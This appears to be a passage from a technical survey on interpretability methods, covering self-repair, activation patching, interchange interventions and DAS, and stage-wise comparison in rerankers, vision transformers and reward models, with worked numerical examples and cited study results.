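Defenders of patching also rely on more than one experiment. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, warns that redundant circuits can complicate patching. It considers evidence for a circuit strong when patching restores a behaviour, ablation destroys it and the effect carries over to new examples. Layers 2, 3 and 5 would not qualify as the comparison stage by this standard, because removing them leaves the score at 3. Only the full set of six layers passes both the patching and ablation tests.

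### Later components that offset what a researcher removes

In the six-layer example, removing one layer doesn't change what the others do, but in language models, later components often change their output in a way that reduces the damage. Researchers call this self-repair.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 32-layer model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. They expected this to lower the answer's score by at least the layer's direct contribution, since the change could also disrupt later layers, but for most layers and prompts the score fell by less. After they replaced an attention layer's output, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late feed-forward layers that normally lower the answer's score lowered it less. For the middle layers,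 these changes together restored about 70% of the loss.

Suppose a matching head adds 1 to the relevance score, and a later neuron reacts to the head by subtracting 0.7. Linear attribution credits the head with 1, but removing the head lowers the score by only 0.3, because the subtraction disappears too. Both numbers are correct. The first measures what the head adds directly to the score, and the second measures how much lower the score would be without the head.

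Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual heads on ordinary text and found self-repair in several model families. On average, it restored only part of the lost contribution, but the amount varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded what was lost. Part of it came from normalisation. If the right answer has a score of 10 and a head contributes 0.5 of that, removing the head should leave 9.5. But if the removal also shortens the residual stream so that normalisation enlarges the rest by 2%, the score is 9.69. It has then fallen by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output. They estimated, as a rough indication, that this effect offsets about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average.

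Earlier work had concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does, and that "repair" is the wrong description. They had four language models judge statements as true or false, and located one or two neurons per model that carry slightly more than half of the verdict. They then weakened the signal in those neurons step by step. If a backup switched on after damage, its activity should stay flat at first and then jump. Instead, 68 of the 81 small downstream units tested changed roughly in proportion to the signal. Of these, 52 had opposed the signal from the start and opposed it less as it weakened, while the other 16 had been reinforcing it.

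In this experiment, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response. This is compatible with the 30% because the two studies measured different quantities in different components. Ahmad and colleagues selected the 81 units because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion that works against the signal may differ elsewhere.

Rushing and Nanda point out that circuit analysis only has to separate important components from unimportant ones. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out after losing part of their measured effect. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly note that even 30% of a large effect is usually visible. This is a good defence of patching when a few heads produce most of the effect, but it is much weaker when many layers each contribute a little, because a 70% reduction could make every one of them look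 unimportant.

### A late verdict without an internal comparison

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, applied attribution, patching and layerwise readouts to two reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM. These 32-layer networks score a chatbot's responses to a prompt, processing each response in a separate run. The preference between two responses is the difference between their scores, computed after both runs, so neither network can compare the responses at any layer.

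Nadaf used about 695 pairs of preferred and rejected responses from the RewardBench benchmark. At each layer, he projected the residual stream for both responses onto the direction that produces the final score. He then recorded where the difference between the two projections first reached half its final size. The table gives this point as a fraction of the network's depth. The last two columns give the rank correlation between the size of a component's attribution and the size of its patching effect, across all 64 attention and feed-forward components.

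| Quality | Half of preference, Skywork | Half of preference, ArmoRM | Attribution and patching, Skywork | Attribution and patching, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 | 0.73 | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Safety | 0.90 | 0.78 | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Correctness | 0.91 | 0.64 | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 | 0.68 | – | – |
| Mean correlation | | | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Skywork processes each response separately, so the late appearance of its preference doesn't show that it compares the two internally. If it had processed them together, a reader of the second column might have concluded that it encodes both for nine-tenths of its layers and then compares them. Skywork may still compare each response with its prompt, but the curve doesn't show where. ArmoRM also scores responses separately, yet its preference appears earlier. ArmoRM combines 19 objectives with weights that depend on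 the prompt, while Nadaf's software by default uses the average of their 19 directions, so the software's readout of ArmoRM is only approximate.

A readout can also be late because the network stores the result of its comparison in a form that the final classifier can't read. Suppose the classifier reads the first entry of a vector. Layer 3 computes a result of 5 and stores it in the second entry, giving (0, 5), and the last layer moves it to the first entry, giving (5, 0). The readout is zero until the last layer, although the network finished the comparison in layer 3. The opposite error occurs when an early result is readable but unnecessary, as in MonoBERT-base.

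Attribution and patching gave their highest scores to components at opposite ends of Skywork. In the helpfulness test, the feed-forward parts of the last three layers had the largest attributions, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points. The feed-forward parts of layers 0 and 1 had the largest patching effects, at 30.31 and 11.53 points, followed by the attention part of layer 0, at 6.09. The late components had almost no patching effect. Nadaf's explanation is that parallel routes can compensate for the loss of a late component, whereas later layers can't make up for damage to an early one.

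The patching method may also contribute. Patching layer 0 at every token largely replaces one response's words with the other's, so it has a large effect regardless of where the network forms its judgment. Because the words in the two responses don't line up, patching can also create a mixture that the network never encounters in normal use. The 30-point effect is far larger than the average 6.4-point score difference between helpful responses and their rejected counterparts, which suggests that the patch did more than swap one response's quality for the other's.

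The correlations come from a single pair of responses for each quality and model, because patching all the components takes about half an hour per pair. They are enough to show that attribution can fail to predict patching effects, but not that the relationship is generally negative. The readouts are better supported because they are based on 95 to 200 pairs per quality.

### Places where an edit works

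Some researchers check whether a layer is responsible for a behaviour by editing it, and count the intended change in behaviour as evidence that it is. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this reasoning on 652 facts for which the 28-layer model GPT-J gave the right answer. For each fact, they added noise to the subject and measured how much restoring a layer's activations recovered the right answer. They then edited a layer's weights to make the model give a false answer.

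The correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, the standard choice for editing, and near zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. The edits succeeded almost completely at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success, other editing methods and a second model.

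Hase and colleagues argue that tracing shows where a running network carries information, while editing shows where an intervention can override that information. They don't conclude that tracing is invalid. Retraining under an attention mask, like editing, shows what is possible rather than what an existing network does.

Follow-up studies disagree. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) repeated an experiment that had traced truthfulness in a language model to 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. With the original, fairly crude edit, editing these heads worked much better than editing randomly chosen ones. When Wang and Veitch optimised the edit for each set of heads, random sets often did just as well. They also edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and five of these single-head edits were each as effective as fine-tuning the whole model.

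By contrast, *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that edits worked better at the layers and words with larger tracing effects. Park and Jo found that the best layers for editing overlapped with those identified by tracing but didn't match them exactly, so they chose the layers to edit by direct measurement.

### More than one correct circuit

The six-layer example has 20 equally good sets of three layers. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this kind of ambiguity in networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes whether two binary inputs differ (the XOR function), which is about the simplest possible comparison.

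Researchers removed parts of a network in every possible way and found 85 circuits that still gave the right answers. Each circuit had, on average, 535.8 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logical steps such as AND and OR. Circuits were counted as different even if they differed by a single connection, so the 85 are not all distinct ideas about how the network works. Even so, the criteria allowed incompatible accounts of which steps the network takes and where. Larger networks had more possible explanations, and networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer.

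Testing every subset of neurons is impossible in a large language model, but *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of particular neuron groups in pretrained models from three families. Alternative groups were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Non-uniqueness therefore also occurs outside toy networks.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts and controls the network's behaviour. They recount that Wu and colleagues defended a patching method this way after Makelov and colleagues had argued that such interventions can activate normally dormant pathways. Such an explanation may be enough for steering a model, but it is less helpful for deciding whether a network encodes first and compares later, because two accounts that put the comparison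 in different layers can predict the same outputs equally well.

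## Tests that can tell a stage boundary from gradual matching

The usual methods can find a comparison stage where there is none, so it is safer to work out what a real stage boundary would imply and test that. If a reranker only encodes the query and the passage up to layer k, and only compares them after that, three predictions follow.

- The encodings are exchangeable. A passage's vectors after layer k don't depend on the query, so a researcher can take them from a run with one query and insert them into a run with another without changing the score.
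- The mixed difference of every activation up to layer k is close to zero, because nothing has yet combined the query with the passage.
- Cutting attention between the two texts up to layer k costs nothing, while cutting it in every layer above k destroys the judgement.

If the layers above k have also stopped encoding, as the definition requires, then cutting attention within each text in those layers should be harmless too. Vast and colleagues cut attention within the passage only from layer 0 upwards, so they didn't test this.

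### Two queries and two passages

Two queries and two passages are enough to test all three predictions. In the opening example, the macchiato and Sinbad queries have the codes 2 and −1, and their passages have the codes 3 and −2. Two hypothetical two-layer networks both output the product of the query's code and the passage's code, as the scorer in that example does.

In the split network, the passage token holds only the passage's code after layer 1, and layer 2 multiplies that code by the query's code. In the interleaved network, each layer computes half of this product, so after layer 1 the passage token holds the passage's code and half of the product.

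| Pair | Score in both networks | Passage token after layer 1, split | Passage token after layer 1, interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| macchiato query, coffee passage | 6 | 3 | (3, 3) |
| Sinbad query, coffee passage | −3 | 3 | (3, −1.5) |
| macchiato query, Sinbad passage | −4 | −2 | (−2, −2) |
| Sinbad query, Sinbad passage | 2 | −2 | (−2, 1) |
| Mixed difference | 15 | 0 | (0, 7.5) |

In the exchange test, a researcher runs the macchiato query with the coffee passage but, after layer 1, replaces the passage token's vector with one from another run.

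| Run that supplies the vector | Score, split | Score, interleaved |
|---|---|---|
| macchiato query, coffee passage (no change) | 6 | 6 |
| Sinbad query, coffee passage | 6 | 1.5 |
| macchiato query, Sinbad passage | −4 | −4 |
| Sinbad query, Sinbad passage | −4 | −1 |

When the vector comes from the same passage with the other query, the split network's score doesn't change. The interleaved network's score falls to 1.5, because the imported vector already contains half of a bad match. Changing only the passage, as the patching studies of MiniLM and Llama did, gives −4 in both networks, so it can't tell them apart. That test is still a necessary control, because if no later layer used the passage token, the score would stay at 6 whatever vector the researcher inserted, and the exchange would seem to succeed.

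The size of the change also shows how much of the matching happens in layer 1. Replacing the macchiato query with the Sinbad query throughout lowers the coffee passage's score by 9 points, and the exchange lowers it by 4.5, so the interleaved network does half of its matching in layer 1. In a deeper network, a researcher could compute the ratio of the second drop to the first after every layer. The ratio should stay near zero up to a stage boundary if there is one, but rise from the first layers if matching is gradual.

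An exchange can fail even when matching hasn't begun. A third network could copy the query's code into the passage token in layer 1 and multiply the two codes in layer 2. The exchange would change its score from 6 to −3, but the mixed difference after layer 1 would be zero.

In the split network, cutting contact between the two inputs in layer 1 has no effect, and cutting it in layer 2 makes all passages tie. In the interleaved network, either cut halves every score but leaves the order of the passages unchanged. A researcher who measures only ranking quality will therefore find that the interleaved network passes the first half of the third prediction, and will need the second half to see that it has no boundary.

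Tests on real networks require the precautions described earlier, such as cutting before the softmax, blocking indirect routes and subtracting a baseline for normalisation. The two queries should also have the same number of tokens, so that positions line up. The mixed difference has to cover every position, because the comparison could happen at [CLS] while the passage's own vectors remain exchangeable.

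### Interchange interventions

The exchange test is an interchange intervention. This method comes from causal abstraction, the study of when a simple algorithm correctly describes the inner workings of a complex system. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, describe it as follows:

1. Write down an algorithm with intermediate variables that might describe the network.
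2. Assign each variable to a part of the network.
3. Choose a base input and a source input, and work out what the algorithm would output for the base if one variable took its value from the source.
4. Run the network on the base with the corresponding activations from the source, and check whether it gives that output.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of trials in which the network's output after activations are swapped matches the algorithm's prediction. Ordinary activation patching makes the same swap but doesn't require the researcher to predict the result from an algorithm.

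Their worked example is a tiny network that computes whether two inputs are both 1. Its two neurons have the values

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and it answers "true" if they add up to more than 1.8. Suppose the algorithm stores each input in its own variable and the researcher assigns the first variable to h₁. The base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). With its first variable taken from the source, the algorithm computes "1 and 1" and outputs "true". In the network, h₁ from the source is 0.60 and h₂ from the base is 0.94. They add up to 1.54, so the network answers "false".

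The network solves the task perfectly, but the assignment fails because the weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mixture of both. After rotating the neurons' values back, the researcher can swap the first input alone. After this swap, the sum is 1.88 and the network outputs "true".

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such rotations automatically. The researcher chooses a layer and how many rotated dimensions each variable may occupy. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation, but not the network, until swapping those dimensions produces the outputs the algorithm predicts.

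### A finished comparison or two separate codes

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on two comparison tasks. In the first, a small three-layer network judged whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true and (A, B, C, C) is false. Using DAS, they found separate subspaces in the first layer for "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal", with an accuracy of up to 1.00, where 0.50 is chance. They found no subspace for the identity of the first object (0.49 to 0.52), and they couldn't extract that identity from the equality subspace either. This network seems to compare its inputs in its first layer, without a separate encoding stage.

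In the second task, BERT read a premise such as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and a version with "car" instead of "taxi", and judged whether the first implies the second. DAS found 256 dimensions of the [CLS] vector in layer 9 that appeared to hold the answer to "does the premise's word imply the other word?", with an accuracy of 1.00. But a second rotation split this subspace into one part for each word, with an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.98, so the subspace largely encoded the two words separately rather than the result of comparing them.

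The first result was misleading because swapping a subspace that holds both codes also transfers the relation between them. The second step is in effect an exchange test, because it pairs one word's code with a new partner. The code still worked, which suggests that BERT had not yet compared the words in this part of [CLS]. However, Geiger and colleagues examined only the [CLS] token, and they reported accuracies on the same data they had used to find the rotations.

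### What a learned search can get wrong

A search that can use any reversible function, not only rotations, can carry out the comparison itself. Network B holds two separate codes of 1 or −1 after its first layer and multiplies them in its second. The function (x, y) → (xy, y) puts the match in the first coordinate, and it is reversible because multiplying xy by y gives x again. Suppose the base is (−1, −1), whose match is 1, and the source is (−1, 1), whose match is −1. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's and reversing the function gives (1, −1), and network B outputs −1, as predicted. The same works for every pair, so the search would find a perfect "match" variable in a layer where network B has only encoded its inputs.

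*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that if the search allows powerful enough functions, and certain other assumptions hold, any algorithm can fit a network. A successful search may therefore not be sufficient evidence that the network implements the algorithm, though researchers usually treat it as sufficient. Restricting the search to rotations reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to untrained networks that performed at chance on the equality task. DAS found nothing in small networks, but its accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input.

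Even copying a single direction between inputs can give a misleading result. The dispute between Makelov and Wu mentioned earlier began with *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), which describes how a direction can combine a part of the activations that no later layer uses with a part that is normally inactive. Suppose a vector's first entry is 1 for a match and −1 otherwise, but later layers ignore it. The second entry is always 0, but the output depends on it. Copying the whole vector from a match (1, 0) into a mismatch (−1, 0) has no effect. Copying only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) produces (0, 1), which changes the output by 1, so the network seems to use the match signal even though later layers ignore it.

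Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, proved that when perpendicular components add up to a whole vector, the effects of copying them separately add up, approximately, to the effect of copying the whole vector. Copying one component can therefore have a larger effect than copying the whole vector only if copying the rest changes the output in the opposite direction. In the example, copying the component along (1, −1) changes the output by −1, which cancels the first effect.

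In practice, a direction learned by DAS often has a larger effect than copying the whole vector. Immediately before the output, copying the whole vector has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. But when Tanyel and Ayvaz tested six small language models on a sentiment task, the single direction that DAS learned there moved the outputs 2.0 to 4.8 times as far. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, instead of rewarding it for ever larger effects. DAS also produced effects at places inside the networks where copying the whole vector had no significant effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend whole-vector copying as the reference, and by that standard, a "comparison variable" that DAS learns at one of these places is not evidence of a comparison.

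Partial swaps can also create activations that never occur in normal use. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof. If a network's normal vectors fill a circle of radius r, then (r, 0) and (0, r), measured from the centre, are both normal. Taking the first entry from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is outside the circle because it is 1.41r from the centre. The same can happen with almost any shape. The team also measured such shifts for three common methods, including a version of DAS. A shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can also activate pathways that the network doesn't normally use. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, an additional training objective kept the activations closer to normal without making the interventions less accurate.

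The two-by-two design avoids part of this problem because it copies whole vectors from real runs. But if the network has already mixed its inputs, the copied vectors may still conflict with the vectors around them.

### Two stages in some vision transformers

The clearest reported case of encoding followed by comparison comes from vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. Every patch can attend to every other from the first layer, so the design doesn't force the network to encode objects before comparing them. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned such networks on two tasks. In the simpler one, an image contains two objects, each with one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours, and the network decides whether they match in both. In the harder one, the image contains two pairs of objects, and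 the network decides whether the pairs show the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or neither does.

Lepori and colleagues measured how much each attention head attends within an object and how much elsewhere. In CLIP's 12-layer image network, attention within objects peaked at layer 3. Attention between the two objects of a pair peaked later, at layer 6 in the simpler task and layer 5 in the harder one. In the harder task, attention between the pairs peaked after that. They call the two phases a perceptual stage and a relational stage. The table shows which of their six networks had these stages.

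| Pretraining | Images (millions) | Two stages | Accuracy, two objects (%) | Accuracy, two pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 | yes | 99.3 | 98.3 |
| DINOv2 | 142 | yes, less cleanly | 99.5 | 98.2 |
| ImageNet labels | 14.2 | loosely | 97.5 | 89.3 |
| DINO | 1.28 | no | 95.6 | 87.7 |
| MAE | 1.28 | no | 98.0 | 93.4 |
| None | – | no | 80.5 | 50.1 |

The two networks with the clearest stages did best, but MAE mixed both kinds of attention throughout and still did better than the ImageNet network on both tasks, so the stages are not necessary for good performance. They also do not guarantee that a network generalises. On realistic images of 3D objects, DINOv2 had similar stages but scored 48%, about chance, while CLIP scored 93.9%.

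Attention patterns don't show what the heads transfer, so Lepori and colleagues also used DAS to swap colours and shapes. They started with an image of two objects that differed only in colour and gave one of them the colour code of an object from another image, so that the colours matched. The two objects in the other image also differed, so copying a finished same-or-different judgement could only have transferred "different". Instead, the network's answer changed to "same". This comes close to confirming the first prediction, because a colour code taken from an object in one pair still worked in another pair. The swaps worked in the early layers of CLIP and DINOv2, but in CLIP they did no better than chance from layer 5 onwards. A control that used the wrong object from the other image failed.

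Next, the team gave both objects made-up colour or shape codes. CLIP did best with sums of two real codes and less well with averages. It had little success with codes sampled from the range of real ones and none with random numbers. So its comparison doesn't depend on memorising particular objects, but the codes do have to resemble familiar ones.

In the harder task, a linear classifier could classify the objects in a pair as matching or not from about layer 5. Adding the classifier's "different" direction to a matching pair, or its "same" direction to a non-matching one, reliably reversed how CLIP treated that pair when the direction was added at layer 5, but not at later layers. So the intermediate judgement can still be decoded from later layers, where the network no longer uses it. The intervention also worked in DINOv2, but much less well in the ImageNet, DINO and MAE networks.

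Lepori and colleagues also rewarded both stages while training a network from scratch. Accuracy on the harder task rose from 50.1% to 94.1% when they used one reward for separate shape and colour codes and another for the staged attention pattern, but it stayed below 55% with either reward alone. Like retraining under a mask, this shows only what a network can learn.

The study didn't test the second and third predictions, because the team didn't compute mixed differences or cut attention between the objects. Attention between objects also rose steadily during CLIP's perceptual stage, so the two phases may overlap. The failure of the swaps from layer 5 onward doesn't show when the comparison happens, since later layers may have stopped using information from the objects' tokens. Tanyel and Ayvaz's findings also raise the question of whether DAS overstated the effect of the swaps, though those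 findings come from language models. Lepori and colleagues knew of the earlier criticism of DAS and ran controls, but copying the whole vector from an object with the same shape and a different colour would be a stronger check.

Later work on larger models broadly supports the two stages but describes them differently. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (*Matching Object or Relation?*, 2026) gave image-reading language models two sample images that shared a pattern, such as small-large-small. The models then chose between an image with the same pattern but new objects and one with the same objects but a different pattern. In the early layers of Qwen3.5-4B, the image with the same objects was more similar to the samples. At about 45% of the network's depth, the image with the same pattern became more similar. Encoding each image separately could produce the early similarity, since those images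 contain the same objects.

The evidence for the later stage is stronger. In Gemma-4-26B, which has 30 layers, setting the outputs of three heads in layers 19 and 28 to zero reduced how often the model chose the matching pattern from 100% to 50%, which is chance. Zeroing the same heads had no effect when the model reasoned step by step before answering. Minegishi and colleagues describe two competing circuits, with the early one favouring a different answer. Lepori and colleagues instead describe an early stage that prepares the objects for the later comparison.

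### Calibration on networks with known structure

Researchers can't check any of these tests against the truth in an ordinary trained network, because nobody knows its structure in advance. Tracr, a tool from 2023, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the researcher knows what each layer does. But most weights in a compiled network are zero, and a method that works on a compiled network may fail on a trained one.

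In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers with known circuits and more realistic weights. Training rewards a network for giving right answers and for responding to swaps inside the circuit as the known program would. It also penalises any change in output caused by swapping a component outside the circuit. Without this penalty, components outside the circuit influenced the answers.

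On the benchmark's 16 main models, a method that tests connections by intervening on them found the true circuits more reliably than attribution patching, a fast approximation. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the models' gradients were very small, similar to the zero slope in the six-layer example. Averaging gradients over several steps largely solved the problem. The type of ablation also mattered. In one model, setting a typical component outside the circuit to zero changed 75% of the outputs, while replacing it with its average changed none.

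InterpBench doesn't include any task that compares two separate inputs. The closest task checks whether all the elements of a list are equal, and another model has a component that detects repeated words within one sentence. Gupta and colleagues also hadn't evaluated DAS on it. InterpBench's training method could produce two networks that match a query to a passage, one that finishes encoding before the texts first meet and one that matches a word or two in every layer. Running the exchange, the mixed difference and the cuts on both would show how often each test finds a boundary in the network that matches gradually. These models are much smaller than real rerankers, so passing would be weak evidence that a test works on rerankers, but a test that failed on them would be hard to trust on anything larger.

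## Reward models: separate scores, separate vectors or a joint reading

Rerankers score how well a passage fits a query, while reward models predict which of two responses to the same prompt is better. A reward model's designers can choose whether the network processes the two responses together or separately.

Developers use reward models to train chatbots from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the chatbot to write responses that the reward model scores highly. A reward model can also pick the best of several finished responses.

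### One score per response

The standard design follows a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it assumes that each item has a hidden strength p, and that item A beats item B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). If r is the logarithm of the strength, this becomes

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

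The network reads the prompt with one response and outputs a score, r, then does the same for the other response in a separate pass. The only comparison is a subtraction of the two scores, outside the network. The difference equals the log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability that the first response is preferred. Scores of 2 and 1 differ by 1, which gives a probability of 0.73. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) states the underlying assumption that preferences depend on the quality of each item and not on any interaction between the two.

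Training uses pairs of responses, but the network doesn't have to process both responses together. The loss is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), which falls as the winner's score rises relative to the loser's. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, analyse why developers might use such losses even when every response has its own numerical rating. If raters score every answer to a difficult prompt two points lower, the shift cancels when the model learns from differences. Lee and colleagues proved that this removes a source of error, although in linear models learning from differences can also make the estimates noisier. Because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on score differences, it determines scores only up to a constant for each prompt.

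### One vector per response

A single score puts all responses in a ranking, so it can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Such cycles can arise even if every rater is consistent. Suppose three people rank three responses as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A Bradley-Terry model trained on their votes fits them best when it gives all three responses the same score.

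Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replace the score with a vector. Their general preference model still reads one response at a time. If the vectors of two responses are (a, b) and (c, d), the log-odds that the first beats the second are

s = a × d − b × c

Swapping the responses reverses the sign of s, so the product is skew-symmetric, and a response compared with itself gets 0. If the second entry of each vector is always 1, s is a − c, as in the Bradley-Terry model. If both vectors have length one, s is the sine of the angle from the first to the second. Three responses at 0, 120 and 240 degrees then form a cycle in which each beats the next.

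| Log-odds of beating | A (0°) | B (120°) | C (240°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |
| B | −0.87 | 0 | 0.87 |
| C | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |

Each of the three responses beats one of the others and loses to the other. As log-odds, s = 0.87 corresponds to a probability of 0.70, but Zhang and colleagues divide s by 0.1 in training, which raises the probability to more than 0.999. The full model adds up several such products, with weights that depend on the prompt.

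Zhang and colleagues tested their model on cycles using a dataset that rates responses for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They built the cycles by changing the criterion between comparisons, so that A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on truthfulness. On four such datasets, their model predicted 100% of the preferences correctly, while a Bradley-Terry model predicted 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%. A single score can get at most two of the three pairs in a cycle right, or 66.7%, so three of these results are close to the limit, although Zhang and colleagues describe the Bradley-Terry model as guessing.

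The experiment shows that separately computed vectors can represent cycles. It is weak evidence that people's preferences are cyclic, because the cycles come from switching criteria. The datasets were also small (216 to 363 instances), and the accuracy figures come from the training dataset, though with different comparison pairs.

### Splitting preferences into a ranking and cycles

With only two numbers per response, the general preference model can't represent a cycle of three responses together with a fourth that beats them all. The three vectors would all have to lie less than 180 degrees ahead of the fourth, but vectors at 0, 120 and 240 degrees don't fit in a half circle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that adding dimensions makes this possible for some cycles, but that for any fixed number of dimensions, there is a cycle that can't be represented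 together with a response that beats all its members.

Their hybrid model gives each response both a score and a vector:

log-odds = r(A) − r(B) + skew-symmetric product of the two vectors

If the dominant response has a score of 2, the others have 0, and the product stays between −1 and 1, the dominant response wins every comparison by at least 1. On artificial data of this kind, accuracy rose from about 50% to 75%, paused, and then rose to 100%. The pause would be expected if the model had identified the dominant response, which settles three of the six pairs, but was still guessing on the other three. The hybrid passed this stage sooner than a general preference model with four numbers per response and ended with higher accuracy.

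The three designs score much closer together on ordinary benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy in percent, using the best vector length where a study tried several. In most RewardBench 2 categories, a model must pick the one good response out of four.

| Benchmark and base model | Bradley-Terry | General preference model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma-2B | 74.85 | 82.29 | – |
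| RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B | 90.56 | 91.90 | – |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma-2B | 55.93 | 56.40 | 57.63 |
| RewardBench 2, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.10 | 70.08 | 70.95 |

The RewardBench figures are from Zhang and colleagues and the others are from Huang and colleagues. Only the first row has a large gap. The hybrid's lead on Llama is within the range that arbitrary design choices can produce, since removing a constraint from a version with longer vectors raised its average from 70.67 to 71.25. Huang and colleagues also point to the category that tests equally good answers, where the hybrid scored 74.51% and Bradley-Terry 73.53%. Those scores are consistent with 102 questions, so the difference is one question.

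More fundamentally, these gains aren't evidence of cycles, because the benchmarks label some responses good and others bad, and a single score per response could reproduce those labels perfectly. The vectors must be helping in some other way, perhaps by making training easier.

The hybrid also does not cleanly separate ranking from cyclic preferences. If its vectors captured only cyclic preferences, they should average to (0, 0), but in one trained model the average was about (0.13, −0.51). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors may therefore also carry some of the ranking.

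### Both responses in one pass

Some developers suspected that scoring responses one at a time would miss small differences between them. In *LLM-Blender*, Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) built a cross-encoder, later known as PairRM, that reads the prompt and two candidate responses together. It outputs a score for each candidate, and the difference between the scores decides the winner. This looks like the Bradley-Terry calculation, but each score can depend on both candidates, so one candidate's score may change when the other is replaced.

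Jiang and colleagues collected responses from 11 language models and had ChatGPT rank them. The responses their joint ranker chose had an average rank of 3.20, compared with 3.50 and 3.66 for two rankers that score candidates separately and 6.14 for a random choice. The rankers also used different training losses, so the gap may not be entirely due to joint reading.

*RLHF Workflow* (2024) offers a closer comparison because both designs were trained on the same data, starting from the same LLaMA-3-8B model. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, the joint model scored 94.7% and the Bradley-Terry model 86.4%. Their scores in the other three categories were within two points of each other. The designs still differ in more than whether they read the two responses together. The joint model outputs its choice as text, which it learned to produce in earlier training, while the Bradley-Terry model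 needs a new output that produces a number.

Newer joint models often write an analysis before the verdict. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained one to list the differences between two responses, mark which ones matter, turn those into criteria, judge both responses on each criterion and then choose a winner. The eight-billion-parameter version scored 86.1% on RewardBench and 76.1% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can ignore style and judge content. ArmoRM, a model of the same size that scores each response separately and that Nadaf also studied, got 90.4% and 67.7%. The joint model did better on RM-Bench and worse on RewardBench, but the two models also differ in base model, training data and the amount of text they generate. The joint model has both responses in its input from the start, so its written steps don't show when it compares them internally.

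*MatrixReward* (2026) builds training rewards by comparing responses on each criterion. When training used separate scores instead, the average result on four benchmarks fell from 63.02 to 57.86.

A reward model can also encode the responses separately and then compare the two vectors with a neural network, rather than reduce each vector to a score and subtract. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) tested whether this works better than subtracting scores. Kirin trained two small networks on the internal states of the language model Ouro-2.6B-Thinking for pairs of chatbot replies, without changing the language model. The network that scored each reply alone picked the reply people preferred in 64.9% of pairs, and the network that received both replies' vectors did so in 65.6%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.0 to 1.4 percentage points,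 and two further comparisons gave differences of −0.3 and 0.0 points.

In a similar test with images of vehicles, *ReinDriveGen* (2026) reports higher accuracy for the pair network, at 95%. Both experiments test how much information a single score loses, which seems to depend on the task. They don't test joint reading by the large network, because it had encoded each item before the small network received it.

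### Cost and order

Scoring N responses separately takes N passes. Jiang and colleagues run every pair in both orders, which takes N(N − 1) passes. Other methods need fewer passes than that. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) compares the current winner with each remaining response in turn, and *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) includes a knockout tournament as an option.

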